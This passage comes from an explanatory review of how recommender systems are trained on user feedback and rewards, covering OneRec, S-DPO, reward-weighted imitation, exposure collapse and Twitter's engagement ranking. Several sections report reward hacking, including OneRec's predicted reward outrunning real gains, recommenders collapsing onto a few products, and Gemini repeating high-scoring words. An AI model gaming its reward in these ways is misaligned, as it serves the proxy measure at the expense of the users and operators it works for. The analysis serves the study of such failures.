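The surveys appeared at random after recommended videos, including ones users had skipped, which avoids the gap in Kuaishou's data. The researchers, all at Meta, tried to predict whether each person would come back to watch videos the next day. Their basic model used 28 days of past engagement, same-day activity, details of the video and some background on the user. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

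| Information used | Accuracy for all users | Accuracy for users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Worth the time | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Bakhshi and colleagues chose the question about returning because it was the only one that made a significant difference. But this test compares people with one another, whereas a ranker has to choose between videos for one person. A devoted user may answer "very likely" after a dull video because she opens the app every morning anyway, and someone about to delete the app may answer "unlikely" after an excellent one. Both answers would help predict tomorrow's visits but would be little help in judging the videos. The record of past engagement accounts for some of this habit, but probably not all of it.

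The live test avoids this problem because it changed which videos people saw. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the answer for any user and video. They raised a video's ranking if the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76 and lowered it if it was below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the effect on return was real but tiny. Reports of content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, which suggests that the recommendations improved in other ways too.

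It is less clear whether the question about returning still measures satisfaction. When each user's answers were averaged within a type of content, answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the time, so the two questions share about 40% of their variation. The correlation with answers about interests was 0.58. In preliminary interviews with eight people, participants clearly separated "Was this good?" from "Will I come back for more like this?" The question about returning evidently measures something related to satisfaction but different from it.

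That difference matters because the researchers chose the question that best predicted whether people would return. People return to an app out of enjoyment, but also out of habit, boredom or worry about missing something, and this method of selection does not distinguish between these reasons. Even a question that measured satisfaction perfectly would fail the test if satisfaction had little effect on whether people came back the next day. For example, a video on fixing a dripping tap may satisfy someone completely and give them no reason to watch another.

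The data offer some evidence against this concern. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, answers about returning correlated more strongly than usual with answers about "worth your time" (0.69). People may plan to return to a source that helped them. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day visits and a 14-day test can't establish long-run value to users. Asking people weeks later whether they were glad they had spent the time would address that question more directly.

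Platforms have a commercial reason to prefer survey questions whose answers are linked to users coming back. TikTok reports a strong correlation between the share of "like" answers in its satisfaction survey and its number of daily users. But a question can help retention even if its answers don't predict it. Meta reports that retention improved after it added the interest survey to Reels, although the answers to that question did not help predict who would return the next day.

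### Rating the same item twice

All these surveys treat an answer as a fact about the user. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) describes an earlier study that checked people's consistency by having them rate the same films at three different times, in varying orders. In an experiment with film trailers, *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) found that only 35% of users gave a trailer the same rating every time. About half used two different ratings and 15% used three or more. Such changes can reverse the ranking of two recommenders tested on people's ratings.

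The newest measurement comes from MovieLens, where some members rated a film again at least 30 days after an earlier rating. Chen and colleagues found 1,444 such pairs from 615 members, with a median gap of 3.0 years. On a scale with ten half-star steps, the two ratings were identical 49% of the time, and their correlation was 0.86. If both ratings are equally noisy, about 14% of the variation in ratings comes from passing noise or changes in taste. When a member had rated two films differently, the later ratings put them in the same order 86% of the time.

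People are therefore less consistent about the exact score than about which film they prefer, which supports using comparisons where possible. The 86% may be too high for a video feed, because people remember a two-hour film, while a survey about a 20-second clip records a brief impression that may be gone an hour later. Repeating the question would not resolve this, because watching a clip a second time is a different experience from watching it the first time.

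Reducing five answers to two changes the effect of this wavering. If Meta draws the line between 3 and 4, a change from 4 to 5 leaves the label the same, but a change from 3 to 4 reverses it. A firm label is least justified in the middle of the scale, and platforms treat middle answers differently. TikTok's model for predicting dislikes puts "neither like nor dislike" in the same class as "like". Kuaishou lets users choose "uncertain". Bakhshi and colleagues left neutral answers out of training because including them made the model worse at separating good videos from bad ones. Their model therefore learned nothing directly about videos that people neither liked nor disliked, which may be a large part of a feed.

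## Training a recommender on feedback

A platform that can predict whether a user will like, share or finish a video still has to decide which video to show first. Older systems do this by adding the predictions together, using weights that engineers choose. Newer systems train the recommender on a reward, as is done with language models, but much of their training data comes from records of what an earlier system showed.

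### A weighted sum of predicted reactions

The formula multiplies the predicted probability p of each reaction by its weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each weight w sets how much one kind of reaction counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which simulates ranking on X, takes its main weights from the platform's open-sourced ranking model. These are 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so one reply counts as much as 27 likes.

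Suppose the model has to rank two posts for a user. The last two columns give their scores with the published weights and with a lower weight for replies.

| Post | Like | Retweet | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a garden | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.205 | 0.100 |
| Provocative claim | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.300 | 0.090 |

The predictions are the same in both cases, but the lower weight ranks the garden first. The order changes at a reply weight of 4. More data would make the predictions more accurate, but it would not show whether a reply is worth 6 likes or 27, because people reply both to thank and to insult each other.

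The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from Kuaishou, describes further problems with the weights. They are hard to tune by hand, they are the same for every user, and raising one reaction often lowers another. Kuaishou has hundreds of such objectives, which enter at different stages of the system, so a change at one stage can undo a change at another.

### Videos as short codes

PPO and DPO both require the probability of the policy's output. A recommender that retrieves candidates with one set of models and ranks them with another does not give its output a single probability, and Kuaishou could not recover the probabilities for its own older pipeline. A generative recommender provides them because it produces an item's identifier one token at a time.

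Kuaishou's generative recommender, OneRec, turns each video into a set of vectors that reflect its content and which other videos the same people watch. A clustering algorithm sorts the videos into groups, and the number of a video's group becomes its first token. The algorithm then subtracts the group's centre from each video's vectors, sorts the remainders into new groups to get the second token, and repeats this for the third. With 8,192 groups at each step, there are about 550 billion possible three-token codes for a catalogue of billions of videos.

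The user's history takes the place of the prompt, and the video's three tokens take the place of the answer. If the policy gives the first token a probability of 10%, the second 20% and the third 50%, it recommends that video with a probability of 1%. Engineers can also sample many recommendations for the same user and score them all, as they would with a language model's answers.

The model first learns by imitation, predicting which video comes next in the records, but the older recommender chose the videos in those records. Kuaishou's team argues that imitation alone therefore cannot get past the older system's limits, so it adds reinforcement learning.

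As a side effect of reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes that the policy produced matched no video. The team added a reward for valid codes and first applied it to the five most probable of 128 candidates. Those five soon became valid, but validity among all 128 rose and then fell. When the team instead applied the reward to five candidates drawn at random, the share of valid codes rose to 95%.

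### DPO with sampled rejections

DPO needs pairs of a chosen and a rejected output, but a user's history contains only the items the user took. In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) use a language model as the recommender. It reads a user's history and a list of candidate titles, and answers with one title. They treat the title the user took next as chosen, and titles drawn at random from the other candidates as rejected.

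Their method, S-DPO, compares the chosen item with several rejected ones at once. Each item's score r is the same log-ratio that DPO uses. The formula for the probability that the chosen item c beats K rejected ones extends the Bradley-Terry model:

P(c beats all K) = exp(r_c) / (exp(r_c) + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K))

The loss is again −ln P. If the chosen item scores 1 and a single rejected item scores 0, P is 73% and the loss is 0.31, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. With three rejected items each scoring 0, P falls to 48% and the loss rises to 0.74, so training pushes harder to separate the chosen item from the rest.

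Training pushes down the rejected items with higher scores more than the others. If three rejected items have scores of 1, 0 and 0, the first receives 58% of the downward push and the others 21% each. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the model learns most from the rejected items it was most likely to recommend.

Recommender researchers used almost the same loss before DPO existed. Bayesian personalized ranking also compares an item the user chose with a sampled item and puts the difference between their scores into the same formula. According to Chen and colleagues, DPO closely resembles this method when the starting model contains no information about recommendation and gives every item about the same probability.

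The table shows how often each method picked the item the user took next. LLaRA is the best of the earlier methods tested.

| Dataset | LLaRA | DPO, one rejected item | S-DPO, three rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads (books) | 52.9% | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| LastFM (music) | 45.1% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| MovieLens (films) | 47.4% | 49.5% | 52.6% |

On books and music, plain DPO achieves most of S-DPO's lead over LLaRA. The film results in the table are all multiples of 1/95, which suggests a test of only 95 cases. S-DPO would then be ahead of DPO by three cases. On the music data, accuracy kept rising as the number of rejected items grew from 1 to 15, the largest number tested.

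### An item never shown is not an item refused

S-DPO treats a film the user watched as preferred to one drawn at random. But the user has usually not refused the random film and may never have heard of it, whereas a rater who compares two answers from a language model has read both.

This usually does little harm. If a user would enjoy 1,000 films in a catalogue of 100,000, a random draw has a 1% chance of being one of them, and 15 draws have a 14% chance of including at least one. But S-DPO speeds up learning by pushing hardest against the rejected items that the model scores highest. If the model is any good, those are the items the user is most likely to enjoy, so this weighting also concentrates the errors.

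The test cannot detect this because it counts a recommendation as correct only if the user chose that item next. Recommending a film that the user would have loved but never came across therefore counts as a mistake in the test as well as in training.

The records lack the counterfactual, which is how the user would have reacted to something else. A standard correction uses propensity scores, the probabilities with which the old system showed each item to each user. To estimate how a new policy would have done, it multiplies every recorded reaction by

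new policy's probability of showing the item / old system's probability of showing it

The same reweighting corrects surveys for people who don't answer. Suppose the old system showed a video to 1% of 1,000 similar users, and the new policy would show it to all of them. The estimate then rests on about ten people, each of whom counts 100 times. If four of them liked the video, the estimate is 40%, and if six did, it is 60%. If the old system never showed the video, there are no responses to reweight. Large platforms often cannot calculate the probability that a user was shown a given video, because several models and many rules decide what appears on the screen.

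### OneRec's first version: a reward model as judge

A reward model can make up for the missing reactions because it can score a video the user has never seen. Kuaishou calls its reward model's output the P-Score. A separate part of the network predicts each kind of reaction, such as a like or a long view, and a final part combines what these parts have learned into a single number between 0 and 1. The model learns from recorded reactions rather than comparisons. For every kind of reaction, the loss pushes the P-Score towards 1 if the reaction occurred and towards 0 if it did not, and engineers set how much each kind counts.

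Engineers still choose the weights in this method, which Kuaishou presents as a personalized replacement for the weighted sum. With fixed weights, the P-Score that minimizes this loss is the weighted average of the true probabilities of the reactions. If a like has weight 1 and a probability of 10%, and a long view has weight 3 and a probability of 50%, the ideal P-Score is (1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.40. A perfectly trained P-Score would therefore rank videos exactly as the old formula does with the same weights, although the new system may predict reactions better than the old one.

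To train the policy, the team selects 1% of the users in its training data. The policy generates 512 videos for each of them, and the reward model scores every one. Training makes videos that score above the average for that user more likely and those below it less likely. No user sees these rollouts, so they require only computing time, but they require too much of it for Kuaishou to run them for every user. The policy also keeps imitating the half of recorded sessions with the longer viewing times, which replaces the KL penalty.

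The team first tried a simpler reward, the predicted probability that the user would watch the video. With 32 candidates per request, reinforcement learning raised time spent in the app from 0.10% below the old recommender's level to 0.39% above it. The number of videos viewed fell from 4.18% below the old level to 9.87% below, so people were watching fewer videos for longer. In another test, the team replaced rollouts from the pretrained model with rollouts from the current policy. The predicted reward rose by 5.6% but time in the app rose by only 0.04%, a gap the *OneRec Technical Report* attributes to slight reward hacking.

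With the P-Score as the reward, users spent 0.26% more time in Kuaishou and 0.22% more in Kuaishou Lite than they did with the same model without reinforcement learning. They also viewed more videos.

In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, the trained policy alone matched the old recommender on time in the app, but likes fell by 2.0% on Kuaishou and 2.6% on Kuaishou Lite. When the reward model also picked the best of the policy's generated candidates to show the user (best-of-n sampling), time in the app rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Lite, and likes rose too. The reward model therefore helped more in selecting from the policy's output than in training the policy.

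### OneRec's second version: reactions to its own recommendations

Once OneRec handled a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, the company had millions of real user reactions to OneRec's recommendations. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (August 2025) uses these reactions as the reward. This removes the need to generate and score extra videos, and the team also expects it to reduce reward hacking.

The new reward depends mainly on viewing time. Because long videos collect more minutes, the system ranks each viewing only against the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. If a user usually leaves ten-minute lectures after one minute but watches four minutes of a new one, that viewing ranks high, even though the user saw only 40% of the lecture. The highest-ranked quarter of viewings in each training batch receives a reward of +1, unless the user marked the video as disliked. Disliked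 videos receive −1, and training ignores all other viewings.

Negative rewards can destabilize training. When the policy already gives a disliked video a probability of 0.1%, the standard update divides by that probability, which makes the update 1,000 times larger even though the probability can hardly fall further. Kuaishou's version divides by a number close to 1 instead. The same change helps with videos from the older pipeline. The team does not know how likely that pipeline was to show them, so it substitutes OneRec's current probability. This allows training to continue but does not correct for the older pipeline's selection of videos.

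Reactions to OneRec's own recommendations were much more useful for training than reactions to the older pipeline's. The team trained two versions on about the same number of examples and compared both with OneRec's first version on Kuaishou. The version trained only on videos recommended by the older pipeline lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.90% and comments by 4.98%. The version whose examples included videos recommended by OneRec raised the number of videos viewed by 0.72% and comments by 6.39%. A policy seems to learn more from reactions to what it would recommend itself, as the KL penalty and repeated labelling also suggest for language models.

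The team then compared training on user feedback, on the reward model, and on a hybrid of the two. The table shows changes relative to OneRec's first version in both apps.

| Measure | Kuaishou: reward model | Kuaishou: user feedback | Kuaishou: hybrid | Lite: reward model | Lite: user feedback | Lite: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
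| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% | +0.50% | +0.17% | −0.40% |
| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% | +0.65% | +0.46% | +0.06% | +0.08% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% | +12.2% | +4.4% | +11.7% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |
| Videos saved | +1.9% | +1.4% | +9.7% | +4.5% | +1.7% | +3.5% |
| Videos forwarded | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% | +15.9% | +7.7% | +6.7% |

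Kuaishou treats time in the app as the most important measure, and the three methods are practically tied on it. User feedback beats the reward model by 0.03 percentage points on Kuaishou and 0.05 on Lite. For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, that is one or two seconds. The company's threshold for a significant change is 0.1%, and the table has no margins of error.

The methods differ much more on comments, follows and forwards, where the reward model did far better than user feedback in both apps. This is expected, because the P-Score counts such reactions and the feedback reward is mostly about viewing time. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* concludes that user feedback favours time and the reward model favours interaction. The watch-time figures for Lite don't fit this conclusion, since the reward model raised watch time three times as much as a reward built from watch time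 did.

The gains over the first version also don't show the value of either reward, because the second version has a new network design and the first was already trained against a reward model. Comparing the columns is fairer, and mainly shows that training increases whichever reactions the reward counts.

To keep the system simple, Kuaishou used only user feedback in a final one-week test on 5% of traffic. With a larger model and longer user histories, the system increased time in the app by 0.47% and 0.74% over the first version, but views of new videos fell sharply in a related test.

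### Copying the better-rewarded choices

In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (2026), Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues at Stanford, Meta and Netflix argue that recommenders should be trained without a reward model. They say that a reward model has to predict a user's reactions to a huge number of items from reactions to very few, and that the policy will learn to recommend items whose reward the model overestimates. They argue that propensity scores would not help, because they are unavailable and would give highly variable estimates where a system nearly always shows the same items.

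Their method is the reward-weighted imitation that taught a robot to peel. The recommender learns to predict the items in the records, and each record counts in proportion to

weight = exp(r/λ)

where r is the recorded reward, such as a star rating, and λ controls how selective training is. A reward of 0 always gives a weight of 1. A reward of 1 gives a weight of 2.7 if λ is 1, and 54.6 if λ is 0.25.

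As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal policy multiplies each item's old probability by this weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the old system showed a film with reward 0 to 90% of users and a film with reward 1 to the other 10%. The better film's share rises to 23% with λ at 1 and to 86% with λ at 0.25. A larger λ reduces how far the recorded rewards move the policy from the old system's.

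If the recorded rewards are exact, this policy is never worse on average than the old system. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove a version for noisy rewards. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

new average reward ≥ old average reward − 2σ × √(2 × ln(2N/δ))

where N is the number of items and σ describes the size of the noise. The theorem assumes that each recorded reward equals the true reward plus an error, that the errors are independent from item to item and average to zero, and that very large errors are rare. The proof also requires the old system to have had some chance of showing every item, and the trained policy to match the ideal formula exactly.

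The loss in average rating that the theorem allows grows only with the logarithm of the catalogue's size, but it is large even for small catalogues. With σ at half a star, δ at 5% and 3,706 films, the average rating could fall by up to 4.9 stars. With 695,762 books, the figure is 5.9. On a scale from 1 to 5, no average can fall by more than 4, so in these cases the guarantee rules out nothing, and the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

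The experiments used three public datasets and one from Netflix. Each test hides an item that the user went on to rate highly (4.5 stars or more in the public data) and checks whether the recommender puts it in its top ten. The table gives the share of successes on the public data.

| Method | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 20M | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all records equal | 24.1% | 30.4% | 5.9% |
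| Weights proportional to r | 26.1% | 31.6% | 6.3% |
| Weights exp(r/λ) | 27.1% | 32.4% | 6.4% |
| PPO with a reward model | 6.7% | 21.4% | 1.8% |
| DPO with a reward model | 1.6% | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Exponential weights did best on every dataset, but on the public data they beat proportional weights by only about one percentage point or less. On MovieLens 1M, they produced 16 more successes in 1,530 test cases. On Netflix's data, they produced almost twice as many successes as proportional weights, and the paper does not explain why the gap was so much larger. The best λ for the public datasets was between about 0.5 and 1.0. Results got worse on either side, as one would expect if a small λ amplifies noise and a large one removes the effect of the rewards.

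PPO and DPO failed badly, but they relied on a poor reward model. Its mean squared error on MovieLens 1M was 1.22, while predicting each film's average rating gives 0.92. This experiment therefore cannot show that RLHF fails with a good reward model, and Kuaishou's live tests show that a reward model can help. Chidambaram and colleagues expect PPO or DPO to do better where reward models generalize well. They also trained DPO on pairs ranked by the reward model, so the experiment does not test S-DPO, which takes its pairs from users' choices.

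The authors blame reward hacking for the collapse, and say that PPO and DPO had the highest reward-model scores on all four datasets. Their tables support this only in part. On MovieLens 1M, PPO raised the reward model's score by 16% while its successes fell by 72%, which is the pattern expected from reward hacking. DPO shows the same pattern on the other three datasets. But on MovieLens 1M, DPO lowered the reward model's score by 13% and still had the worst results, so something else must have gone wrong.

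The test also favours imitation. It counts a recommendation as a success only if the item is in the records, so a policy that found a better item outside them would get no credit. This is unlikely to explain a fall from 24% to 2%, but only a live test could show what users would have thought of the recommendations.

### When the recorded reward is wrong

Chidambaram and colleagues call their method "immune to reward hacking" because it does not use a reward model. The policy therefore cannot learn to favor an item because a reward model overrates it. Since the policy learns by copying recorded choices, it also stays close to items that people have seen.

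But a policy can hack a recorded reward too, if it measures satisfaction poorly. Suppose the reward is viewing time. A clear one-minute repair video gets 0.4, and a video that keeps viewers waiting for an ending that never comes gets 0.9. With λ at 0.25, each record of the second video counts 7.4 times as much as a record of the first, even if every viewer regretted watching it.

The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that errors average to zero. The error from a viewer falling asleep during one video averages out over many records, but the error from a reward that overrates drawn-out videos every time does not. More records will only reinforce the policy's wrong ranking. The "true reward" in the theorem is then the average viewing time, not the viewer's satisfaction.

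A subtler problem is that when one network serves all users, generous raters have more influence on it than strict ones. Adding one star to all of a user's ratings changes nothing in the ideal formula, because it raises every item equally. In training, however, it multiplies the weight of all that user's records (by 7.4 if λ is 0.5).

A single round of training can do only limited damage because the policy stays close to the old system's choices. But platforms retrain continually, and each new set of records comes from the latest policy. If the drawn-out video starts with 10% of views and the repair video with 90%, the drawn-out video's share rises in the ideal case to 45% after one round, 86% after two and 98% after three.

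Recording a better reward would fix this. A survey answer about satisfaction is closer to what the platform wants than viewing time is, but very few views have one. A model would have to predict the missing answers, and the policy could then exploit that model's errors.

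## How recommenders exploit a reward

A platform can compare a reward model's predictions with what users then do. OneRec's predicted reward once rose much more than time in the app did, which suggests that its policy had found videos the reward model overrated. A policy can also favor videos that gain viewing time by dragging out a promised ending. In that case the predictions can be accurate, and the mistake is rewarding viewing time. A better reward model, or less optimization against it, helps when a policy exploits the model's errors, but if the target itself is poor, a better model only helps the policy reach that target.

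### Fewer products for the same users

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained small language models to recommend products from two Amazon datasets, Beauty and Sports. Each model reads up to 20 items from a user's history and generates the code of the next one. The models first learned to imitate recorded histories, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward based on scores from SASRec, a conventional recommender trained on the same histories. For each history, the model generated 16 candidates, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. SASRec's scores are useful as a reward because they grade every candidate, whereas a reward for matching the user's actual next item is zero for almost all of the 7,819 Beauty products.

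Li and colleagues counted how many different products the policy ranked first for at least one user. They also measured the hit rate, the share of users whose actual next item was among the policy's top ten. Across 15,750 Beauty users, reinforcement learning cut the number of first-ranked products from 1,317 to 837, while the hit rate went from 8.51% to 8.43%, a difference well within chance. Across 19,679 Sports users, the number fell from 840 to 169 and the hit rate from 4.73% to 4.18%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The researchers define exposure collapse as a fall of at least 30% in the number of first-ranked products. Exposure collapse also happened when they gave each product a single token of its own instead of a code in several parts.

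The overall hit rate on Beauty showed no sign of a problem. The loss was among people whose next item was moderately popular. Their hit rate dropped from 3.46% to 3.15% on Beauty and from 1.23% to 0.54% on Sports.

### The part of a score that every user shares

When SASRec ranked the catalogue directly for the same users, its top recommendations included 3,407 different Beauty products and 1,356 different Sports products. Its scores therefore contained plenty of information about individual tastes, but the policy trained on them did not learn it.

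To find out why, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score = the item's average score over all users + a remainder for this user

An invented example with three users and two products shows what the split does.

| User | Shampoo, score | Beard oil, score | Shampoo, remainder | Beard oil, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 7 | 9 | −1 | +5 |
| User 2 | 9 | 2 | +1 | −2 |
| User 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
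| Average | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by score gives beard oil to user 1 and shampoo to the other two, for an average reward of 8.7. A policy that ignores everyone's history and always recommends shampoo gets 8.0, so nearly all the reward is available without learning anything about individuals. This shared part of the reward is probably also the easiest to learn, because every user's data favour the same product, while the remainders favour a product for some users and count against it for others.

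If the reward is the remainder alone, the shortcut no longer works. Recommending shampoo to everyone or beard oil to everyone earns 0 on average. Matching products to people earns 2.0.

### Controls and a correction

Li and colleagues tested this by training the same starting model on different rewards. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the starting model.

| Reward | Beauty: products ranked first | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: products ranked first | Sports: hit rate |
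|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| SASRec's score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Remainder only | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Remainder divided by its spread | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |
| SASRec's score minus a popularity penalty | 1,377 | 8.52% | 349 | 4.47% |
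| Match with the actual next item | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |

Random rewards changed almost nothing, so reinforcement learning does not narrow the recommendations by itself. Training on the item averages left 32 products for 15,750 people. On Beauty, the number of first-ranked products fell as the average contributed more to the reward: 1,830 with the average removed, 837 with the ordinary score, and 358 with the average's contribution doubled. These experiments show that the averages contribute to the collapse, but not how much of the original collapse they account for.

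The correction takes little computation. Before training, SASRec scores the whole catalogue for 4,000 recorded histories, and the researchers store each product's average. During training, they subtract that average from each of the product's scores. A second adjustment divides the remainder by its typical size for that product, because a product whose scores vary widely between users can otherwise still receive outsized rewards. This adjustment made little difference on Beauty but more than doubled the variety on Sports.

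Some products score well for everyone because they suit nearly everyone, and subtracting the average also discards that information. On Beauty, training on the remainder alone lowered the hit rate to 8.13%, about 60 fewer hits than the starting model had. Subtracting only half of the average avoided this drop, with 1,349 first-ranked products and a hit rate of 8.50%. Those figures are almost the same as before reinforcement learning, so a corrected reward at best avoided harm on this dataset.

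SASRec's own accuracy makes that less surprising. When it ranked the catalogue directly, its hit rate was 6.95% on Beauty and 3.81% on Sports, lower than the language model's after imitation alone, so a policy that learned to copy SASRec perfectly would have become worse at the test. The plain reward for matching the actual next item, which also penalizes wrong candidates according to their rank, produced higher hit rates than any SASRec-based reward in the table. The correction is therefore most useful to a team that has another reason to train on a conventional recommender's scores.

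Multiplying the KL penalty by ten did not prevent the collapse, leaving 847 first-ranked products on Beauty and 192 on Sports. Li and colleagues did not try a stronger penalty. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty did not improve the result at a given distance from the starting model. Penalizing popular products worked better, but popularity accounts for only 38% of the variation in average scores on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

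The pattern held for four kinds of scorer and, on the Beauty dataset, for two more language models. All the models are small (at most about 1.5 billion parameters), and both datasets come from Amazon. No user saw the recommendations, which matters because variety is easy to increase by making recommendations worse. With another scorer on Sports, dividing the remainder by its spread raised the number of different products ranked first from 412 to 3,079 but lowered the hit rate from 4.75% to 3.92%.

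### High-scoring words

A cruder version of this failure occurred in a Google system meant to widen people's interests. Recommenders that learn from past behaviour tend to offer more of what a user already watches. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes how Google and YouTube use the language model Gemini to counter this on a short-video platform with billions of users. Gemini takes two topics from a user's history and proposes a new one, and a conventional recommender then chooses videos from that topic. Running Gemini at every visit would cost too much, so the team computes its proposals for pairs of topics in advance.

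The first version learned from fewer than 8,000 examples and sometimes proposed topics with no logical connection to the user's interests. More examples did not help, and Gemini already had a 40% chance of repeating its training data. The team then tried standard RLHF, fitting a reward model to users' reactions to earlier proposals, such as clicks and viewing time, and training Gemini against it. The policy collapsed every time. After 5,000 steps, the share of proposals in the required format had fallen from over 99% to 2%. The policy also kept repeating words that the reward model scored highly, such as "cat", "BTS" (a Korean pop group) and "toys".

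Like the shampoo in the example, these words seem to score high for almost anyone. This is only a guess, because Wang and colleagues do not split the scores into averages and remainders. The broken format is easier to explain, because the reward model learned from users' reactions to topics the system had actually served and so had no data on malformed answers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF is insufficient for tasks with a strict format and a fixed vocabulary, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because they do not describe a separate reward for correct format or a limit on which words the policy could produce. OneRec needed a format reward before most of its codes were valid, and Li and colleagues prevented invalid codes by allowing the policy to generate only codes that exist.

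Google solved this by no longer training the generator on the reward. Gemini now produces five times as many proposals as the system needs, and the reward model, itself a version of Gemini, picks the best fifth. This method, called best-of-n sampling, limits the damage a wrong score can do. If 1% of the generator's proposals are about cats, then on average at most 5% of the selected ones can be, however much the reward model overrates them, whereas reinforcement learning sets no such limit. The same limit applies to malformed answers, so they stay rare if the generator rarely produces them.

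In live tests, people watched and finished more of the recommended videos than with the generator alone, and they engaged with a wider range of topics. The proposals became slightly less novel but remained more novel than those of the platform's other recommenders. However, a version of the reward model trained far beyond the point where its predictions stopped improving learned too much detail and chose topics that users liked less.

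The live tests also compared two ways of training the reward model. One version learned from the rate of positive reactions to each topic, and the other from pairs of topics ranked by those rates. The version trained on rates did slightly better. Each rate combines the reactions of many people, which probably removes much of the difference between generous and strict users that makes comparisons attractive elsewhere.

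### Rewards without a scoring model

In *OxygenREC-v2*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese online retailer JD.com also distrust a separate scorer because, according to earlier research, its scores are unreliable for outputs unlike its training data. Their practical complaint is that industrial systems combine several rewards (for correct format, ranking, relevance and variety), and engineers have to balance them when they conflict.

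One recommender takes its reward from records of user behavior. It generates several lists of products for a user, and each list gets credit for every token that matches the products the user then clicked, put in the basket or ordered. If only a product's first token matches, the list gets partial credit for the right kind of product. Training then reinforces the list with the most credit.

Because exact matches are rare, a second copy of the model gives the policy more detailed guidance. The copy receives some of the products the user chose later, and the policy learns from the copy's predictions without receiving those products itself. During training, the developers also give the policy a record of whether the user clicked on a product, added it to the basket or ordered it. On the basket page, they can then request products likely to lead to an order, and on the home page, ones likely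 to attract a click.

A bizarre recommendation gets this reward only if somebody chose the product, which closes the loophole that Google's policy exploited. As with all logged data, though, a product that the user never saw gets no reward.

On recorded data, the new version did better on six of seven measures than a version trained on a ranking model's scores. In live tests against the company's previous recommender, it raised the rate at which users clicked and bought by 1.6 to 4.4%, and the value of sales by 2.8 to 6.8%. The developers also changed the earlier training, so the live figures do not isolate the effect of the reward.

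### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Recorded behaviour is a good reward only if it reflects what people want. An order costs money, so it is fairly strong evidence that the buyer wants the item, but someone may reply to a post only because it made them angry.

Twitter, now X, released its ranking code in 2023 and became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The formula was a weighted sum in which a reply counted as much as 27 likes. A reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. An argument between two strangers therefore scored very well.

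The ranking increased engagement, as its designers intended. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with a chronological one. An experiment published in *Nature* in 2026 likewise found that people assigned to X's algorithmic feed engaged more, according to Nature Asia. These results give no evidence that the ranking exploited errors in the predictions.

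In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's feed from outside to find out whether users wanted what its ranking selected. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and covered the page so that the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets in random order. For each tweet, they asked what its author seemed to feel, how the reader felt, whether it was political, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked about its leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and the reader's view of each side afterwards.

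Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one accounts for people's choice of whom to follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed. The survey question is also needed because users might prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow, in which case the ranking would only be giving them what they want.

The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would move the average tweet to about the 59th percentile of the chronological feed, and a difference of 0.75 would move it to about the 77th.

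| Readers' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked feed were both more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents (−0.17) and a slightly better one of their own side (+0.08). The ranked feed also made readers a little happier overall (+0.12).

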